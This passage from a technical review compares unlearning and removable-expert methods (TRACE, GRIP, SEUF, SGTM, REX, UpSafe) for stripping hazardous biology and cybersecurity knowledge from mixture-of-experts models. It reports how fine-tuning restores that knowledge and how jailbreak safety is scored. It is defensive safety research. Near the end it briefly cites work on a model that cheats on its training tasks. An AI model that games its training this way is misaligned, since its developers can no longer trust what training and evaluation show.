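| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE: MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.9% | 59.5% | 49.0% | 56.7% |
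| Gradient difference | 25.6% | 23.0% | 31.3% | 37.2% |
| SEUF | 26.1% | 49.2% | 28.3% | 45.5% |
| ESFT | 28.3% | 53.2% | 24.9% | 51.0% |
| TRACE, equal weights | 26.6% | 57.3% | 24.9% | 53.4% |
| TRACE | 27.1% | 58.2% | 26.4% | 55.4% |

Selecting the experts raised the MMLU score by 34 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and 16 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The weights added 0.9 and 2.1 points, respectively, and both models also forgot slightly less.

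Reweighting made a larger difference when Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained to forget the Harry Potter books, raising its score on knowledge it should keep from 55.2 to 66.0. The original model scored only 62.5, so the training also taught it some of the retain set, which came from a fan wiki about the same books.

A better retain set may make the weights unnecessary. Xie and colleagues found that ordinary gradient difference with harmless text on biology and cybersecurity did about as well as TRACE with Wikipedia text. Harmless text on these subjects is harder to collect, but it reaches the right experts without any adjustment.

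For always-active experts, p_f and p_r are both 1, so the retain term applies to them in full. Zhuang and colleagues used gradient ascent, which has no retain term, on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The model scored 51.0% on MMLU when they trained only the target expert, 46.5% when they trained six routed experts in one layer, and 35.5% when they trained the target expert and four always-active experts. They conclude that always-active experts make poor targets because they hold common knowledge, but the drop in MMLU might be much smaller with a retain term.

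### Comparing the cost to general ability

SEUF is the only one of the three methods that all three teams tested. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on Qwen1.5-MoE with RMU, SEUF scored 53% on MMLU and GRIP scored 61–63%, and both methods removed a similar amount of cybersecurity knowledge. In Xie and colleagues' tests on the same model, which removed biology as well, SEUF scored 49.2% and TRACE scored 58.2%. Each newer method beat SEUF by about 8 to 10 points in its own team's tests.

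GRIP's higher score probably comes from the test format, so it doesn't show that GRIP is better than TRACE. Zhu's team put example questions in the prompt, which usually raises scores, and Zhuang's team did not. The unedited Qwen1.5-MoE scores just under 60% in the other two papers, so without a difference in format, GRIP's 61–63% would mean that unlearning had improved the model. The comparison with models without experts has a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues list 70% on MMLU for an unlearned Zephyr-7B, which scored 58.5% before unlearning in the original WMDP tests.

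The ordinary methods may also perform better than these results suggest. A model that scores 23% on MMLU has collapsed, and gentler training or stopping earlier might have prevented this. Ordinary unlearning doesn't always damage MoE models so badly. Jin and colleagues tuned nine standard methods on newer models. Using RMU, they cut Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's biology score from 83.2% to 44.1% and left MMLU unchanged at 82.4%, although later fine-tuning brought the biology score back to 78.3%.

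### Erased knowledge or avoided experts

Routing stability is measured only on the retain set, so it can't show whether a model has lost the knowledge or just no longer routes to the experts that hold it. A model could have perfect stability on the retain set and still send every question about hacking to different experts than before. GRIP's conditions don't directly forbid this, though Zhu and colleagues argue that they make it harder because the same router rows handle both retain and forget text. Adding the forget set to the conditions weakened the forgetting, raising the WMDP score from 24% to 31%.

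They therefore ran a separate test on the forget questions whose routing had changed. They made the unlearned model use the experts the original model would have selected, much as Liang's team did when it tested whether safety training only reroutes requests. If the knowledge was still in those experts, accuracy should rise.

| Method | Accuracy with the model's own routing | Accuracy with the original routing | Rise with other prompts |
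|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | 26% | 37% | 11.5 points |
| SEUF | 25% | 33% | 8.5 points |
| GRIP | 24% | 27% | 4.5 points |

So some of the knowledge survived ordinary unlearning, but how much is uncertain. If Qwen3-30B-A3B had started at 57.6%, as its successor Qwen3.5 did in the tests by Jin's team, the 11-point rise would be about a third of the loss. The rest of the knowledge could be gone, or the changed model could be unable to use it. The original experts now receive altered hidden states, and their outputs go to altered later layers, so a small rise is weak evidence of erasure.

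The last column shows the average rise when the researchers changed only the prompt, for instance by adding five example questions. This rise is about as large as the one from restoring the routing. Some of the surviving knowledge could therefore be recovered without overriding the router, so the router's avoidance of certain experts can't be the whole explanation.

A further experiment separately tested the two ways GRIP differs from SEUF, which are its stricter constraint on the router and its training of all experts instead of one. With GRIP's constraint, accuracy under the original routing rose by 7 points when one expert was trained and by 3 when all were. With SEUF's softer penalty, it rose by 8 points when one expert was trained and by 7 when all were, but training all of them lowered MMLU from 58% to 47%. This supports the suspicion that editing one expert blocks access to knowledge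 that other experts still hold.

The other two papers offer less evidence on this question. Zhuang and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would recover forgotten facts about people and found none. The router also still ranked the target expert first, so the model didn't bypass the edited expert, but this doesn't show that the other experts had forgotten anything. Xie and colleagues report only test scores for TRACE. TRACE leaves less room for bypassing edited experts because it freezes the routers and trains many of the experts that handle the subject, but frozen routers didn't prevent selection shift in the earlier experiments.

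A more direct test would copy the edited experts into the original model and leave everything else unchanged, so that the original routers and attention send them the same kind of input as before. If the model could still answer the WMDP questions, the experts would have kept their knowledge, and the low score after unlearning would have another cause. If it couldn't, the experts might have lost the knowledge, or their outputs might be disrupting later layers, as RMU trains them to do. To check for disruption, researchers could replace each edited expert with its average output and see whether the model could answer the questions again.

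## Evidence from separation: training new experts to hold what should be removable

In-place unlearning has to work with the division of labour that training produced, and most experts that process hazardous text also process ordinary text. A developer could instead train one part of the model to hold the hazardous knowledge, keep that knowledge out of the rest, and then delete that part. Researchers first tried this on models they trained from scratch. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues adapted the idea to finished MoE models with a method called REX, which adds new experts to hold the hazardous knowledge. Deleting these experts left more than half of each model's above-chance score on hazardous questions, so REX also needs ordinary unlearning. But what the deletion did remove was much harder to restore.

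### Controlling which weights learn from which text

This line of work starts with gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*. In ordinary training, every piece of text can change every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the text's label. Hazardous text still passes through the whole model, but training on it changes only a designated group of neurons. Deleting those neurons after training should remove what the model learned from that text.

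Gradient routing is more useful when some labels are missing, because a developer with perfect labels could leave hazardous text out of the training data. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to make it bad at stories that mention forests or trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also did more damage to the model's performance on other stories. They attribute the stronger removal to absorption. Once the designated neurons have learned about forests from the labelled stories, those neurons also help predict the unlabelled ones, so the other weights have fewer errors to correct and learn less about forests.

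A comparison method that sent labelled forest stories to one expert and all other stories to another didn't have this effect. Deleting the forest expert made the model worse at forest stories only when every forest story was labelled. Otherwise, the other expert had learned about forests from the unlabelled stories. Absorption seems to require that the removable part also runs on unlabelled text.

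In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method into selective gradient masking (SGTM). Text labelled as hazardous changes only the dedicated weights. They turn off the dedicated weights for a sample of the safe text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model normally. In a model with 254 million parameters, they confined knowledge of biology from Wikipedia to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. After those weights were deleted, the model needed 350 steps of training on a mix of biology and other text to match an ordinary model on biology. A model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 350 steps, while a model unlearned with RMU needed 50. SGTM made the original training about 5–6% less efficient.

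In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language one removable module each. When half the labels were missing, deleting a module left the model about as good at that subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With filtering, the figure was 85%. These modules have no learned router, so the developer decides which ones run. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes an MoE model that does have a router. Developers can withdraw a dataset from it by removing that dataset's expert. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news.

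### How REX builds its removable experts

SGTM and the modules of Roland's team control what each part learns from the start of training. Jin and colleagues tested REX on three finished models, in which the knowledge has already spread: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2, each with 40 layers of 256 routed experts, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with 30 layers of 128. All three also have always-active experts or an equivalent network. The hazardous text came from the biology and cybersecurity collections published with WMDP, and the general text came from educational web pages.

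REX starts by finding the eight experts in each layer with the largest routing gap between hazardous and general text. This gap is sensitive to a text's subject, which is a problem when searching for refusal experts but helps here because REX targets experts that handle a subject.

REX then copies each of these source experts, including its router weights, and adds the copy to the layer as a new expert. A copy gets almost the same router score as its original, so the two would compete for the same tokens. REX therefore weakens the originals by a fixed factor, between 0.3 and 0.7 depending on the model and subject. Leaving them at full strength would make it much harder to route hazardous text to the copies, and training would take far longer. Setting them to zero would severely damage general capability. Weakening them also causes some loss, but later training on general text can repair part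 of it.

The next stage trains the routers and routed experts under different rules for the two kinds of text.

| Part of the model | On hazardous text | On general text |
|---|---|---|
| New experts | Run and may learn | Don't run |
| Original routed experts | Run but don't learn | Run and learn |
| Routers | Learn | Learn |
| Attention and always-active experts | Run but don't learn | Run but don't learn |

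The original experts do not train on hazardous text, so their knowledge of it should fade as they adapt to general text. "Relocation" is a slightly misleading name for this, because in four of the six combinations of model and subject, including biology in Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues set the new experts' learning rate to zero. Those experts stayed as they were when copied from the originals, while training changed the routers and the original experts.

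Two extra losses train the router to separate the two kinds of text. The first depends on z, the average share of routing weight that goes to the new experts. For Qwen3.5 it is

6 · max(0, 0.75 − z) on hazardous text, and max(0, z − 0.02) on general text.

If the new experts receive half the weight on hazardous text, the loss is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, and it disappears once they receive 75%. But a small share of the weight doesn't mean that an expert is idle, since the router can select it and give it little weight. The second loss therefore applies to the selection itself. On each general token it equals

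max(0, 0.1 − (s − h)),

where s is the eighth-highest score among the original experts and h is the highest score among the new ones. If s is 1.0 and h is 0.95, the loss is 0.05. If h is 0.9 or lower, it is zero. This matters because nothing blocks the new experts from running on general text once training ends, so the router has to keep them out by itself.

The division was only partial. On biology text, the new experts' share of the routing weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. On cybersecurity text, for which there was much less training data, their share reached only 35–47%. On general text, it was as high as 20% in one case, despite the 2% target.

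Finally, REX removes the new experts and applies RMU to the remaining experts in a few early layers as a cleanup. The developer keeps the removed experts and can put them back for authorised users, such as biosecurity researchers.

### How much the deletion removes

The table shows accuracy on the biology or cybersecurity part of WMDP and on MMLU.

| Model and subject | Original | New experts deleted | Deleted, then cleanup | New experts put back | MMLU, original → after cleanup |
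|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 → 77.2 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 61.9 | 85.0 → 81.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 71.0 | 74.3 → 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 43.2 | 28.2 | 46.5 | 82.4 → 80.7 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 45.1 | 26.3 | 52.8 | 85.0 → 84.1 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 38.9 | 74.3 → 71.9 |

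Jin and colleagues emphasise that removing the new experts from the cleaned Qwen3.5 model lowers its biology score by 48.4 points, from 80.8% to 32.4%, and changes its MMLU score by less than 3 points. Compared with the original model, the MMLU score fell by 5.2 points. Before the cleanup, removing the new experts lowered the biology score by only 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%.

The larger figure may overstate how much knowledge the new experts hold. The cleanup trained the remaining experts in layers 7 to 9 to scramble the hidden state on hazardous text. Putting the new experts back lets such text bypass the scrambling, so later layers may again receive input they can use. Up to 30.5 points (62.9% minus 32.4%) of the 48.4 could therefore come from knowledge that remained in the rest of the model. Putting back only the new experts in layers 7 to 9 would test this. If most of the score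 returned, the new experts in the other layers would matter little.

About two thirds of the original above-chance score in biology survived the deletion in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, and 84% survived in Gemma 4. Some of the surviving knowledge must be in the original routed experts, which lost only part of it, and some may be in attention and the always-active experts, which this training never changes. The experiments don't show how much is in each. The surviving knowledge is the reason for the cleanup, which in five of the six cases also edits the always-active experts or their equivalent.

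MMLU doesn't measure every side effect. After Gemma 4 lost its cybersecurity knowledge, its score on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, although later fine-tuning raised it to 69.9%.

### Which steps matter

As a control, the researchers deleted eight random original experts per layer from Intern-S2 instead of the new ones. Averaged over five random choices, the biology score was 78.9%, compared with 79.4% before the deletion and 64.3% after deleting the new experts. As in the suppression studies, this is a weak control, because eight random experts would normally carry about 3% of the routing weight, while the new experts carried at least 65% on biology text. Deleting the eight original experts most used on biology text would have been a fairer comparison.

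Another experiment removed parts of the training procedure, again for biology in Intern-S2 and before any cleanup. The first column of figures below is the score after deletion plus the reported drop.

| Training procedure | With the new experts | After deletion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full REX | 79.4 | 64.3 | 15.1 |
| New experts may run on general text | 80.7 | 65.9 | 14.8 |
| No routing losses | 84.0 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
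| Neither (gradient masking only) | 84.2 | 68.4 | 15.8 |

Full REX gives the lowest score after deletion, and Jin and colleagues conclude that both additions help to move knowledge out of the original experts. But deletion lowers the score no more than it does with gradient masking alone. The additions lowered the score by 4.8 points before deletion and by 4.1 points after it, so they seem to have weakened the model's knowledge of biology overall instead of concentrating it in the new experts. The differences are small and come from one run per procedure on one model.

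The order of the final steps made a much larger difference. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed. The table shows WMDP scores before and after this fine-tuning.

| Model and subject | Cleanup only, no new experts | New experts deleted before fine-tuning | New experts deleted after fine-tuning |
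|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 41.6 → 78.8 | 32.4 → 63.0 | 32.4 → 42.8 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 33.3 → 81.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 29.6 → 55.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 48.5 → 71.5 | 33.6 → 55.7 | 33.6 → 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 31.8 → 43.5 | 28.2 → 35.9 | 28.2 → 27.3 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 30.9 → 44.7 | 26.3 → 35.9 | 26.3 → 29.8 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 30.9 → 37.6 | 29.4 → 35.7 | 29.4 → 34.0 |

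Cleanup alone lowered the initial scores more than deletion alone did, but its effect on biology largely disappeared after fine-tuning. When the researchers deleted the new experts first, Qwen3.5 ended at 63.0% and Intern-S2 at 64.6%, almost the same as their scores after deletion without cleanup (62.9% and 64.3%). In these two cases, fine-tuning seems to have undone the effect of the cleanup but not the effect of the deletion.

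The full method, in the last column, had the lowest final score in all six cases, even when compared with the usable results from nine standard unlearning methods. In Qwen3.5, RMU was the best of these nine before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning raised its score from 44.1% to 78.3%, while REX's rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. For cybersecurity in Gemma 4, though, REX finished only 1.5 points below the best alternative.

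Jin and colleagues attribute the advantage of deleting the new experts last to the router, which sends text related to the hazardous subject to those experts during fine-tuning. The new experts absorb the resulting changes, so deleting them removes the changes too. However, the fine-tuning data can't have contained much biology. Another possibility is that the new experts mask the damage done by the cleanup. Training repairs the scrambled layers to reduce the errors they cause, so it repairs less if the new experts are there to keep those errors small.

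Under either explanation, the protection depends on having the new experts attached during fine-tuning. The developer can fine-tune with them attached before release, but the public version doesn't include them. Fine-tuning that version is closer to the middle column, where biology in Qwen3.5 returned to 63.0%, still well below the 78.3% for RMU. A user could also train on biology text directly, as Shilov and colleagues did with their small model, but Jin and colleagues report no such test.

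### Cost, labels and neighbouring subjects

REX takes little compute compared with training a model from scratch. For Qwen3.5, the relocation stage used 273 million tokens for biology and 12 million for cybersecurity. Adding eight experts to a layer of 256 enlarges it by 3%, and the router still selects eight per token, so the computation per token hardly changes.

The method needs text already sorted by subject, and it may tolerate missing labels less well than SGTM does. Absorption requires the removable part to run on unlabelled hazardous text, but REX blocks the new experts on everything labelled as general. If the educational web pages include some virology, the original experts have to learn it, like the second expert in the forest experiment. Nobody has tested this by deliberately mislabelling part of the data.

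Even perfect labels would leave it unclear where a hazardous subject ends. After REX removed biology, accuracy on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU fell by 20 to 22 points, compared with 1 to 3 points on the other subjects. Removing cybersecurity lowered accuracy on the four computer-science subjects by 15 to 23 points. Either shared functions or the labels could explain these losses. The hazardous collections cover whole research areas, so the router learns to recognise biology papers rather than hazardous content.

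The cleanup alone was at first far more selective than REX. It reduced Intern-S2's score on hazardous biology to 33.3%, nearly as low as REX did, but left its score on MMLU's biology and health subjects at 85.8%, compared with 68.2% under REX. Fine-tuning then restored almost all of the hazardous knowledge. In these experiments, only REX's removal lasted, and it also removed much of the model's ordinary biology knowledge. Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate subjects cleanly when they overlap this much. Cloud and colleagues also expect gradient routing to improve the trade-off but not eliminate it.

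### Adding experts for safe behaviour

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe℃*, instead added experts that are meant to stay and make the model respond safely. They started with dense models, which have no experts. For every layer, they trained a linear probe to tell harmful requests from benign ones using the hidden state at the last token, then picked the three layers where this worked best. In each of these layers, they kept the original feed-forward network as a general expert, added three copies of it as safety experts, and put a router in front.

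Training had two stages. First, the safety experts and the router learned from 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses, while the general expert was switched off. Then the researchers froze all the experts and trained only the router, on the same requests and 915 benign ones. The added loss for each request is

−log p(safety experts) if it is harmful, and −log p(general expert) if it is benign,

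where p is the share of the router's probability. A "safety temperature" between 0 and 1 lets the developer shift the router toward either side later, without retraining.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe replies to jailbreaks rose from 65.2% to 90.8%, compared with 77.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset. The model still answered 94.0% of the harmless questions in XSTest, about as many as before. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe replies rose from 40.4% to 72.4%, but the model answered only 82.0% of the harmless questions, down from 96.4%. The safety measure is lenient because it counts a reply as safe unless the judge gave it the worst of five ratings.

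UpSafe changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge in place. Even at the highest safety temperature, Llama scored 70.9% on MMLU, compared with 71.2% for the original model. The safety experts began as copies of a general network and evidently kept its general abilities. The added protection lasts only as long as the router can use the safety experts, which a company can ensure on its own servers but not after it has released the weights.

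Removable parts can hold unwanted behaviour as well as knowledge. Ward, Hu and colleagues used gradient routing to confine a model's tendency to cheat on its training tasks to an adapter (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, 2026). Deleting the adapter removed nearly all of the cheating. REX is designed for released weights, but it targets only knowledge and doesn't teach a model to refuse. A model without virology knowledge could still write a threatening letter. It might also be able to use hazardous information that a user pastes into the prompt, a weakness that Shilov and colleagues expect in models trained with SGTM.
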